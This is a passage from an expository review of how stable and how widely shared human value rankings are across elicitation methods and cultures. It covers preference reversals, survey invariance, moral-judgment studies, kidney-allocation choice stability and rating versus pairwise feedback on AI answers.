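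Another test looks only at people who were offered almost exactly the sum they had named. They would be indifferent if their stated valuations were exact, but those valuations contain error. Someone who names an unusually low price for a lottery probably values it a bit more than that, so they should tend to refuse a sure sum equal to that price. In the 1,748 cases with unusually low prices, 55.1% took the safer option, though stable preferences predict less than half. In the 1,532 cases where the sum was above average, 63.4% took it, as predicted.

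The most powerful test assumes that preferences and errors all follow normal distributions. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the newer experiments into 84 groupings, each of which compared one lottery with four or six different alternatives and involved 815 people on average. For each grouping they estimated:

P(choose safer option) = Φ(α + β₁(y − v̄) + β₂(y − v))

Here *v* is the person's own valuation, *v̄* is the average valuation, and Φ converts the sum in brackets into a probability. The β terms capture how attractive the offer is compared with the average valuation and with the person's own. The constant α captures any remaining tendency to choose the safer option. If average preferences are the same under both methods, α should be zero.

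It differed from zero by more than chance in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%), and a second method of estimation rejected stability in 69 (82%). The lean had no common direction, since choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. It did depend on the kind of comparison:

| Comparison | Average difference (positive if choices are more cautious) | Chance of taking the safer option when it should be 50% |
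|---|---|---|
| Sure sum and a lottery with two outcomes | $5.51 | 63% |
| Sure sum and a lottery with three outcomes | −$11.46 | 42% |
| Two lotteries with two outcomes each | $1.68 | 54% |

These figures come from the first method. The second method's results agree for the first two rows but show a small difference in the opposite direction for the third.

Differences of this size aren't trivial, though with so many people in each grouping even a trivial difference could be statistically significant. Noise is also unlikely to explain them, because the model allows for a different amount of noise in each method. But the model doesn't allow for lopsided errors or preferences, and the valuations were somewhat lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean. O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that every rejection could mean either that preferences changed or that one of the supporting assumptions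 was wrong.

People's positions were partly stable. The correlation between the indifference values behind their choices and their stated valuations averaged 0.36, and it was between 0.31 and 0.42 for the middle half of groupings, weighted by size. Noise lowers this correlation, so the correlation between the underlying preferences must be at least as high. The average falls within the range of 0.30 to 0.50 that Merk and colleagues regard as typical when two methods measure the same trait.

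### What is left of preference reversals

The classic reading of preference reversals is that people construct their preferences, and that choosing makes them more cautious than pricing does. The second claim now looks too general, because the reversal changes direction when a lottery has three outcomes instead of two. Slovic's compatibility principle is that people give extra weight to the prize when they name a price. It was designed to explain the pattern found with simple bets, and needs an addition to explain the opposite pattern.

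The first claim has lost some of its support. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose the safer bet about half the time but priced it higher only about one time in nine. Stable preferences could barely produce that combination, and only if nearly everyone preferred the riskier bet and chose almost at random. But noise still can't easily explain the student who consistently ranked the bets one way in repeated choices and the opposite way in repeated prices. Repeated answers from one person are much better evidence than a difference between two percentages, but few experiments collect them.

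Disagreement between two methods is therefore no longer enough to refute the claim that values are stable. The 80% to 90% of experiments that pass the weaker test do not prove the claim either, since the same newer data mostly fail the stronger test. Most plausibly, people start with a real but loose preference, and the method shifts it by an amount that depends on the kind of options they face.

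### Whether choices deserve priority

Many economists would trust people's choices over their statements because people have to live with what they choose. That is right when the aim is to predict the same kind of choice. For example, a city that needs to know how many residents will buy a bus pass should rely on sales in similar cities, or at least correct its survey for hypothetical bias.

In some ways, choices measure what people value less well than statements do. A yes-or-no choice contains less information than a price. The newer experiments also suggest that choices were about twice as variable as valuations, and if preferences are stable, the extra variation must be noise. This noise matters for Bernheim and Rangel's P* because a single mistaken choice can remove a ranking from it. Framing can bias either method, so O'Donoghue and colleagues don't conclude that valuations are better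 and recommend collecting both.

Choices also don't reveal people's reasons. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, point out that someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. They used a survey in which 1,376 people helped a Dutch municipality plan its energy policy by dividing 100 points among six options. Of these, 876 explained at least one choice in writing, which gave 3,229 explanations.

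Participants' choices sometimes conflicted with their explanations. A participant might support an option that seemed to express sustainability but mention only its cost. Liscio and colleagues then gave priority to the explanation, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Their estimates of people's values were closer to those of human evaluators when they explicitly addressed these conflicts.

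The evaluators were not the participants, however, so the result shows that explanations help other people interpret a choice, not that the explanations were true. Someone who picked the cheapest option and wrote about future generations may have given the reason they would like to have had. The conflict between choice and explanation could also come from the software that sorted the explanations, which sometimes misclassified them. Liscio and colleagues propose that an AI system should point out the conflict to the person who made the choice, who can then correct the system's interpretation, give further reasons or change the choice.

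## Whether the common ranking of values across countries survives other methods

Schwartz and Bardi found a common ranking of values across 63 nations, with benevolence first and power last. One person's statements and choices often conflict, but individual errors partly cancel out in averages over many people, so the common ranking might hold under other methods even if few individuals' rankings do. But everyone in their samples filled in the same rating survey, so the order could come from what people value or from the survey's design.

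The distinction between order and position applies to countries as well as people. The common ranking depends only on the order of values within each country, so a fault that invalidates comparisons between countries may not change the ranking.

### When a questionnaire works the same way in two countries

To test for measurement invariance, or whether a questionnaire works the same way in every group, researchers model how people answer each item:

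x_ijg = τ_jg + λ_jg · V_ig + e_ijg

Here x_ijg is the answer of person i in country g to item j, and V_ig is how important the value is to that person. The loading λ_jg is how strongly answers to the item depend on the value in that country. The intercept τ_jg is the expected answer to the item in that country when V_ig is zero, and e_ijg is random error. Cieciuch and colleagues distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

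| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | Whether the same values appear |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values relate to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Intercepts matter because local customs can raise everyone's answers to an item. In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) give the example of a personality item about being helpful and unselfish. In China, the social norms known as *renqing* require generosity, so people may agree with the item because of the norms rather than their personality. If the norms added half a point to everyone's answer, the country would score half a point higher on that item even if its people were no more agreeable.

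According to Cieciuch and colleagues, earlier tests of the 21 portraits in the European Social Survey had to merge some neighbouring values, leaving seven instead of ten, and those seven reached metric but not scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore use the survey to compare how strongly valuing tradition goes with being religious in Spain and in Sweden, but it is riskier to use it to test whether Spaniards value tradition more than Swedes do.

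Longer questionnaires do better. A version with 40 portraits reached partial scalar invariance between Poland and Germany for every value except stimulation. Partial invariance requires only two items per value to work identically in both countries, and a longer questionnaire is more likely to include two that do.

The later 19-value questionnaire reached exact scalar invariance for 10 of its values across eight countries. Exact invariance requires loadings and intercepts to be equal in every country. Cieciuch and colleagues then reanalysed the same 3,011 people's answers with a more lenient test, which allows small random differences between countries as long as they average zero, and all 19 values passed. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had already dropped nine items that measured their values poorly. Women made up at least 58% of every sample, and none of the countries was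 in Africa or East Asia.

Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications on personality and values and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. They report partial invariance for the 21 portraits but still warn against drawing conclusions from differences between countries' averages.

These failures undermine the common ranking of values less than they undermine rankings of countries. In Schwartz and Bardi's general samples, benevolence scored 2.37 points higher than power, so an intercept error of half a point could not reverse their order. The same error could easily reorder self-direction, universalism and security, which scored within 0.04 points of one another.

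Passing the scalar test would not prove the ranking right either, because the test compares each item only with the same item in other countries. It can't detect whether the power items sound worse than the benevolence items everywhere. Schwartz and Bardi argue that the wording matters little, since the survey exists in 39 languages and each translation changes the items somewhat. That rules out a quirk of English vocabulary as the explanation for the ranking. But translators try to preserve meaning, so a description of power that sounds unpleasant in English should sound unpleasant in the other languages too.

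### Habits of answering and comparisons with neighbours

People's response styles, or habits in using a rating scale, differ between cultures. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), the psychologist Thomas Talhelm and three collaborators note that people in some cultures tend to agree with more survey items, even ones that contradict each other. This can make one country appear to value everything more than another does.

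A habit of giving high ratings can't create the common ranking, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the order unchanged. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for such habits, but some researchers doubt that doing so is harmless. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) accept evidence that a person's average rating carries real meaning and isn't just a tendency to tick high numbers. They still make the correction because they want to know how people trade values off against one another, and the correction keeps that information.

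The reference-group effect is a bigger problem. People often judge themselves against those around them, so an American may report being fairly collectivist after comparing herself with other Americans. If answers depended only on how good a value sounds and how people compare with their neighbours, the comparisons would average out within each country, and every country would rank values in the same order whatever its people cared about. We would therefore expect this effect to produce some of the agreement that Schwartz and Bardi found.

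In *Validity Problems Comparing Values across Cultures and Possible Solutions* (1997), Kaiping Peng, Richard Nisbett and Nancy Wong compared the values of Chinese and American participants using rankings, ratings, attitude scales and behavioural scenarios, which describe a situation and ask what a person would do in it. They checked the results against the judgments of people who knew both cultures well. The rankings, ratings and attitude scales matched those judgments poorly, and the scenarios matched them better. Peng and colleagues suggest that value words may mean different things in the two countries and that people may be comparing themselves with their neighbours. Scenarios reduce both problems because they specify the situation and the possible actions.

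This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between countries that rest on ratings alone. It is not decisive, because experts can share a stereotype, and a method that reproduces it would then look accurate. The study also examined differences between two countries, so it doesn't show whether scenarios would change how values rank within either country.

### What went wrong with collectivism

Collectivism is the best-known cultural difference that questionnaires failed to find. Scholars of East Asia expected people there to put more weight on obligations to their group than Westerners do. Talhelm and his collaborators cite a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference in collectivism between East Asia and the West. The journalist Eric Dolan reports that one earlier analysis concluded that Japan was less collectivist than the United States (Dolan (2026), in *Massive study upends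 our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*).

Talhelm and his collaborators accept that response styles and reference groups distort answers, but they think researchers made a more basic mistake about what collectivism is. The questionnaires mixed general warmth towards people with practical duties within particular close relationships. An American can be warm to strangers and feel little obligation to house an elderly parent. In September 2026 the team published a new scale that measures only the duties, which they call responsibilism, with data from more than 12,000 people in 100 cultures. Scores differed greatly between East Asian and Western societies, and they correlated with behaviour such as how often several generations live together and patterns of blood donation.

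Finding the expected difference is weak evidence that the new scale is right, because the researchers designed it after years of failing to find that difference. The behavioural results are better evidence, because living with one's grandparents takes up space and time, while a person who ticks boxes about duty might just be repeating a cultural slogan.

The same confusion could affect benevolence, the value at the top of the common ranking. Schwartz's 19-value theory splits benevolence into caring (devotion to the welfare of people in one's group) and dependability (being a reliable member of the group). Two countries could both put benevolence first, one mainly out of affection and the other mainly out of duty. An assistant that advised people in both countries to "put family first" might then recommend phoning a relative in one country and offering a relative a place to live in the other.

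### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981. Ronald Inglehart used its data to place countries on two scales. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion and authority, to secular values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and personal freedom. Christian Welzel developed a related measure of "emancipative" values, or support for free choice and equal opportunities.

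José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested these measures for invariance in *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey* (2016). They found that the items were not related to each other in the same way across most of the world, and that the measures were comparable only among a small group of wealthy democracies. For example, support for divorce could correlate with support for gender equality in one country but barely at all in another. A score that adds them together would then mean different things in the two countries.

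Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that the tests are the wrong way to judge the measure. They argue that a country's score can be meaningful even if the items barely correlate among its citizens, much as a price index is useful even if bread and fuel prices move separately. They would instead check whether countries' scores relate to other national characteristics, such as the strength of democracy, as the theory predicts, and they report that the scores do.

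This defence is reasonable if the aim is to predict which countries will be democratic. It is less convincing as evidence about what people value, because a bias can also correlate with national characteristics. For example, if schooling makes people better at recognising which answers belong together, and countries with more schooling are more often democratic, scores could track democracy partly because of how people answer. Finding out what people in a particular country care about still requires items that mean the same thing there as elsewhere.

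### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three sets of data that measure values differently. The Schwartz Value Survey covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the portraits covered 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. To find how much countries differ, researchers split the variance in people's scores on a value into two parts:

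share between countries = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first part, σ²_between, is how much countries' averages differ, and the second, σ²_within, is how much people in the same country differ. For most values, the between-country part is a small share of the total variance. If that share were 10% for some value and scores followed a normal distribution, a random person from a country one standard deviation below the average country would still outscore a random person from a country one standard deviation above it about 32% of the time.

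Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People nearly everywhere agreed that values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important. The researchers also rule out response styles and reference groups as explanations. The result holds in three data sets, which makes it the best evidence that the common ranking doesn't depend on one survey. However, all three data sets rely on people describing themselves.

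Conformity was the only value that looked like a good measure of culture, in that people tended to agree on it within countries but not between them. It also came first in every black African sample in Schwartz and Bardi's data. On average, an African country's ranking correlated more strongly with those of its neighbours (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students) than with the common ranking (0.80 and 0.73). In other regions the two correlations were almost the same. Africans therefore seem to share a ranking of their own rather than depart from the common one at random.

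The survey failed to separate several of the ten values in only six of 123 samples, which came from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda. Some of these samples were also among those that disagreed most with the common ranking. Schwartz and Bardi think that poor data explain part of the disagreement, but that the answers were good enough to reveal the alternative ranking. The high agreement within Africa supports them, since random noise would not make neighbouring countries resemble one another. However, a shared difficulty with abstract words could also produce this resemblance. A survey that used portraits or scenarios in those countries would help to distinguish a real difference in values from a difficulty with the wording.

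### Whose ranking an average is

Even if a country's average ratings are accurate, they may not match anyone's values there. Witte and colleagues object to treating the average person as the embodiment of a culture. Suppose half the people in a country rate benevolence 5, security 7 and self-direction 2, and the other half rate them 5, 2 and 7. The averages are 5 for benevolence and 4.5 for each of the other two, so benevolence ranks first in the country although nobody there ranks it first.

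Witte and colleagues start instead from Schwartz's circle, which predicts a full ranking from a person's top value. Someone who puts stimulation first, for example, should put hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. They correlate each person's ranking with ten such ideal rankings and assign the person to the closest type, or to none if no correlation reaches 0.50. They then describe a country by how many of its people belong to each type.

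The common ranking is not very typical by this standard. The order from Schwartz and Bardi's 13 general samples most closely matches the universalism type, with a correlation of 0.66. The circle predicts that someone of that type would rank tradition above security, but the common ranking puts security fourth and tradition ninth. One would expect this kind of mismatch from averaging many different people. Evidence for a shared core should therefore include the share of people in each country who put benevolence above power, as well as the order of the averages.

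Picture-based surveys of children provide another check. Döring, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, gave one to 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. The children's values already had the adult structure and the common order. The ranking therefore can't come entirely from abstract vocabulary. But children of that age have spent years hearing adults praise kindness, so the result doesn't favour Schwartz's explanation over Maio and Olson's view that values are truisms.

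### Moral rules in the records of anthropologists

Ethnographies, the detailed accounts that anthropologists write of the societies they live in, avoid rating scales altogether. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used them in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) to test a theory that morality consists of ways to cooperate. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

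- helping one's family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of these behaviours. They found 962, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly from someone could be admirable because it showed the thief was not afraid of them.

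In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to search the texts for words associated with each of the seven cooperative behaviours. They found all seven widely across the world's regions. Searching for words is faster and more consistent than using human coders, but it measures how often a topic comes up, which can reflect the anthropologist's interests as much as the society's. Both studies looked only for the seven behaviours the theory names, so neither could have found a widespread moral rule unrelated to cooperation.

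The agreement is impressive because ethnography has so little in common with a questionnaire, but it doesn't establish a ranking. Knowing that people in 60 societies approve of both bravery and respect for property doesn't show which they would give up for the other. The two conflicted in the one exception, Chuuk, where bravery could take priority. Ethnographies support a list of things that nearly all societies count as good, but the list doesn't help when those things conflict, which is when people need guidance.

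### Accidents with and without an equal option

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) used a website to confront people with such conflicts. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The researchers varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the potential victims, among other features, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. They collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

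Three preferences stood out worldwide: to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied across three broad clusters of countries, and the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the cluster that included many East Asian countries. The visitors chose to take part and were not representative of their countries, so these differences are less certain than the large number of decisions might suggest.

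Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the Moral Machine website made people save one group or the other, so someone who thought age should not matter had no way to say so. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they added the option of treating both parties equally. Most participants chose it for features such as age, sex and social status.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's P*, the preference for the young need not be an artefact of the format. Suppose someone spares the child when there are only two options but chooses equal treatment when it is offered as a third. They never choose to spare the old person when they could spare the child, so sparing the child still ranks above sparing the old person, and equal treatment ranks above both. The two methods are then compatible, but a preference between two unequal treatments doesn't show that someone wants unequal treatment.

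This reconstruction describes one hypothetical person. Bigman and Gray questioned different people from the website's users, so their results don't show how many individuals hold both preferences. Even so, a developer who programmed cars to favour the young because of the website's data would be acting on people's second choice when their first was available. An elicitation method that leaves out a popular option can produce consistent answers that people wouldn't want anyone to act on.

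Bago and colleagues repeated a set of experiments in 45 countries on trolley problems, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. In every cultural cluster, people judged the sacrifice differently when the agent used personal force, such as pushing the victim, than when the agent acted from a distance. In Western countries, this difference also depended on whether the agent intended the harm, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters. Because the main result compares two judgments from the same country, a national habit of giving high ratings would not produce it. Collectivism and individualism had no strong relation to the judgments, but recent problems with measuring collectivism make that finding hard to interpret.

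### Whose welfare comes first

The Moral Expansiveness Scale is a sorting task that lets people treat things equally without explicitly asking them to. People place 30 entities (people, animals and natural objects) in four rings by how much moral concern each deserves, and any two can share a ring. American studies found a typical order: family and friends, then members of one's own group such as a co-worker, then outsiders such as a foreign citizen, then the environment, and criminals last.

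*Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern* tested this order among 6,665 people in 41 cultural groups. On average, 11 of the 13 rankings in the American order held in each group. Countries culturally closer to the United States had an order closer to the American one. Putting family and friends above other members of one's group was among the rankings that held most often. Cultures and individuals both differed most over animals and the environment.

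In *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?*, Dolan (2026) reports that the participants in the published version were university students. Students in different countries may resemble one another more than their compatriots do, so the agreement could be weaker in whole populations. Dolan also reports that only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Because the groups split almost evenly on this question, it is hard to guess a person's answer without knowing which group they come from.

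Representative surveys find a similar division. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) combined data from 7,443 students with answers from 640,178 people in the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. In each data set, at least 25% of people valued nature above humans, about 35% valued humans above nature, and up to 40% put neither first. National characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation, so most of the disagreement is among people who live under similar national conditions.

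The disagreement is also stable across methods, since it appears both when people sort entities into rings and when they answer a national survey. A policy of acting only on shared values could not settle a choice between a forest and a refugee settlement. Letting each government set its own ranking would not remove the problem, because people disagree within countries as well as between them.

### Countries moving apart

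Most of the data behind the common ranking date from the late 1980s and the 1990s. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev used the World Values Survey to track changes in values across 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. They found that countries had grown further apart, most of all on values that stress tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries moved furthest from the rest, while values became more similar among countries in the same part of the world.

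Many of the survey's questions are narrower than Schwartz's values, for example whether homosexuality or divorce can be justified, or whether children should learn obedience. Two countries could move apart on all of these while people in both still ranked benevolence first and power last. The evidence of divergence also comes from the survey whose comparability Alemán and Woods dispute. But if items work differently in different countries and those differences stay constant over time, they should distort the size of the gap more than its direction of change. A growing gap is therefore somewhat better supported than the exact distance between any two countries.

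Countries can also change in the same direction at different speeds. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten everyday rules. These had generally become more permissive, but societies still differed in which behaviour they accepted in which situations. An AI system that based its idea of shared values on one decade's surveys would need updating, soonest on tolerance and authority, which people argue about most.

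### Which comparisons recur

The table sorts the comparisons by how well they hold up when the method changes. Different people usually took part in each study, so none of the rows shows that a person would give the same answer with each method.

| Comparison | Where it recurs | Where it changes or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence above power | Averages from ratings, portraits, best-worst choices and children's pictures | Costly choices across many countries |
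| Approval of seven kinds of cooperation | Human coding and machine searches of ethnographies | Which one wins when two conflict |
| Family and friends above other members of one's group | Most of the 41 cultural groups | Whole populations, and methods other than sorting |
| Harm by personal force judged differently from harm at a distance | All cultural clusters in 45 countries | How far it depends on intention |
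| Security, conformity and achievement | Usually in the middle of the list | Their order, even between teachers and students; conformity comes first in black African samples |
| The young above the old in an accident | Forced choices in most countries | Most people prefer equal treatment when they can choose it |
| Foreigners above forests | Nowhere reliably | People divide over it in sorting tasks and in national surveys |
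| East Asia more collectivist than the West | A scale of duties, and living arrangements | Scales that include general warmth |

Benevolence and power are the strongest candidates for a shared core, but few real decisions require choosing between kindness to one's friends and domination for its own sake. To test whether the agreement extends to harder cases, researchers could give the same people in Ghana, Japan and Brazil a rating survey, scenarios with an "equal" option, and a choice that requires them to give something up. They could then count how many people in each country rank the values in the same order across all three. This would measure the stable core and the shared core in one study, which the research on national averages has not done.

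## How much guidance the stable part gives

Nearly every society ranks benevolence above power, but this doesn't help a doctor decide which of two patients should get a kidney. A target limited to the stable core is useful only if it settles a good share of the decisions people face. Researchers have measured that share for a few kinds of choice, with very different results.

### Groceries and payment plans

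The best result for the stable core comes from *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021), in which Bouacida and Martin applied P* to two data sets. P* ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In the first data set, 102 students chose how to receive €48 in instalments. Four plans paid after three months and again after nine: €16 then €32, €32 then €16, €24 both times, and €8 then €40. The students chose from every possible menu of two, three or four plans, then did the same with four plans that had three instalments, making 22 choices each. The second data set recorded ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people who lived alone.

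Fifty-four of the students and all the shoppers made choices that no single ranking could explain. Removing every option that P* ranked below another on the same menu left these students with an average of 1.32 plans per menu and the shoppers with 1.31 baskets of groceries. The students' menus had about 2.5 plans on average, so P* often narrowed them to a single plan.

Bouacida and Martin summarise this with an index devised by the economist Reinhard Selten:

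m = r − a

Here r is the share of choices that a theory predicts correctly, and a is the share of options that it allows. A theory that allows every option is always right but scores 1 − 1 = 0. P* never contradicts the choices used to build it, so r is 1 in these data and the index depends only on how far P* narrows the menu. If it allows only one plan out of four, the score is 0.75. P* averaged 0.46 on the students' menus, where the highest possible average was 0.58, and 0.95 on the shoppers' much larger menus, where the highest possible average was 0.96.

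The students' scores are less impressive for menus of two, where P* averaged 0.40 out of a possible 0.50, so it ranked 80% of pairs. Which pairs it leaves unranked also matters. If P* doesn't rank someone's two favourite plans out of four against each other, it gives no winner on any of the four menus that contain both, whereas a gap between their second and third choices affects only the two menus that contain both of those but not the favourite. Among the students, the plans that P* couldn't compare tended to be ones that ranked well against the rest.

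In these data, the menu varies much more than the elicitation method. The students always picked a plan from a list and never rated or priced the plans. Any two plans appeared together on only four menus. The shoppers always showed their preferences by buying things. Packaging, hunger and the order of a list could still have affected people's choices, which is why Bouacida and Martin had expected P* to give little guidance. But they warn that P* could give less guidance where someone actively manipulates the framing, as a change of elicitation method does.

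The shoppers' results probably also depend heavily on their budgets. P* ranked 99.2% of the pairs of baskets that a typical shopper had bought. If someone buys a large basket one month and a small one in a month when they spend less, P* ranks the large one higher. Buying the small basket doesn't contradict this ranking, because the large one was too expensive that month. Many of these comparisons may therefore show only that people buy more when they spend more.

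### Kidney choices repeated over several days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder decision. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts: the patient's dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking, past serious crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions, about two days apart.

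People changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when most of the facts favored the same patient. In one such pair, the first patient would gain five more years of life than the second, but the second did better on the other seven facts. Answers changed more often when the facts were evenly balanced. In one of these pairs, the first patient had three dependents and a normal weight, but also two serious crimes and a daily drink. The second had no crimes and didn't drink, but was obese and had no dependents.

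Keswani and colleagues measure this with response stability:

RS = (times the person chose their usual patient) / (times the pair appeared)

A person's usual patient is the one they chose at least half the time, so the score runs from 0.5 to 1. Someone who made ten choices by coin flip would score about 0.62 on average, since one side usually comes up more often by luck. The average on the hardest pairs was 0.80, well above that, so most people had some preference even there.

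A second measure, model stability, tests whether people weighed the facts in the same way from one session to the next. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a model that gave each fact a weight. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients:

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is how often the two models agree, and p_exp is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.70. Identical models score 1. Scores were slightly lower when more time had passed between sessions (a correlation of −0.12), so people's weights seem to have drifted a little.

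The people with the steadiest answers tended to use the fewest facts. Of the 404 people, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures. They mostly relied on a few considerations, and increasingly on the most important one as the sessions went on. The 153 people in the less stable half on both measures used more facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether the first group simplified because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Either way, a core built from unanimous answers would reflect the views of people who look at one or two facts more than those of people who try to weigh all eight.

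Instability remains a problem even when a model is trained on each person's choices. The main model that Keswani and colleagues tested had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

### How unanimity shrinks the core

P* makes no allowance for slips, so these rates of change are a serious problem for it. If someone truly prefers one patient but slips at a fixed rate *e*, independently each time, the chance that P* still contains this preference after *n* questions is:

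(1 − e)ⁿ

| Number of questions | Slips 6% of the time | Slips 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 73% | 33% |
| 10 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 29% | 1% |

People who completed all five kidney sessions saw each repeated pair ten times, so ten questions is not an extreme case. Each added method means at least one more question and another chance to slip, so a more thorough test leaves a smaller core even when the preference never changes. Ranking four patients from best to worst takes six comparisons. If each pair came up ten times, all six would stay in the core only about 2% of the time, even at the lower rate of slips.

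Under these assumptions, P* almost never ranks two patients in the wrong order. That would take a slip on all ten questions, which has a chance of about one in ten million at the higher rate. When P* is wrong, it has nearly always left out a preference that people really have.

The table understates how many preferences survive if some people slip much more often than others. Suppose half of people never slip and the other half slip 40% of the time, which also averages 20%. About half of all preferences would then survive ten questions, instead of 11%, and nearly all of those would belong to the people who never slip. The large differences between participants in the kidney study suggest that real data lie somewhere between these two cases. An AI system using such a core would have plenty of guidance about some users and almost none about others.

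### Allowing for slips

One fix is to accept a ranking if the person gives the same answer often enough, for example in eight cases out of ten. The next table shows how often different thresholds would record a true preference. The last column shows how often they would record a preference when the person has none and flips a coin each time.

| Same answer required in | True preference, 6% slips | True preference, 20% slips | No preference |
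|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 54% | 11% | 0.2% |
| At least 9 | 88% | 38% | 2% |
| At least 8 | 98% | 68% | 11% |
| At least 7 | Over 99% | 88% | 34% |

Someone has to decide how to weigh missing real preferences against including invented ones, and the answers alone can't settle that. A film recommender could reasonably use a threshold of seven out of ten, because a bad recommendation wastes only an evening. A hospital would want a stricter threshold, but if it is too strict, the hospital will have no guidance for most patients and will have to decide on some other basis.

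A threshold can also hide the disagreement between methods that the core is supposed to detect. If eight of the ten questions are ratings and two are prices, a person whose prices always contradict their ratings will still pass a threshold of eight out of ten. A better rule would allow for slips within each method, which P* does not, but still require the methods to agree. With five ratings and five prices, it could require the same answer in at least four of each. This rule would record a true preference 94% of the time at the lower rate of slips and 54% at the higher one, and it would record a preference where none exists about 7% of the time.

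The other repair is a statistical model of noise. Keswani and colleagues use a standard one, named after Bradley and Terry, to estimate how difficult each person finds a pair:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ_F β_F · (A_F − B_F)

A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on fact F, such as years of life gained, and β_F is the weight this person gives to that fact. The sum is the difference between the patients' scores. When A scores 2.75 higher, the person chooses B by mistake 6% of the time, and when A scores 1.39 higher, 20% of the time. If the sum is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either. Because every answer helps to estimate the same eight weights, a few mistaken answers do little harm, and the model can rank patients whom the person has never compared.

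However, this model assumes that people slip more often when two patients are closely matched and that each extra dependent or year counts as much as the last. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the second assumption. In the paper's model, a person first edits each fact, for example by noting only whether a patient has any dependents, and then combines the edited facts into a choice. The model predicted kidney choices at least as accurately as earlier models, and it is easier to check against people's own explanations.

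But one of the axioms behind it is that the order in which two patients appear makes no difference. Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as partly prescriptive, and this one is a reasonable standard for good decisions. As a description of real people, though, it rules out a framing effect in advance. A model that used the same weights for ratings, prices and choices would rule out even more, because it would treat every systematic difference between methods as noise. Anyone using a noise model to find the stable core should therefore fit it separately to each method's data before comparing the results.

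### Ratings and rankings of AI answers

AI developers face the same decisions when they collect feedback. In an early study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of annotators score single answers from 1 to 7. Another group saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The preferences inferred from the first group's scores differed from the second group's choices about 60% of the time.

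| Result for the pair | Share of 500 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie and the other favours an answer | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

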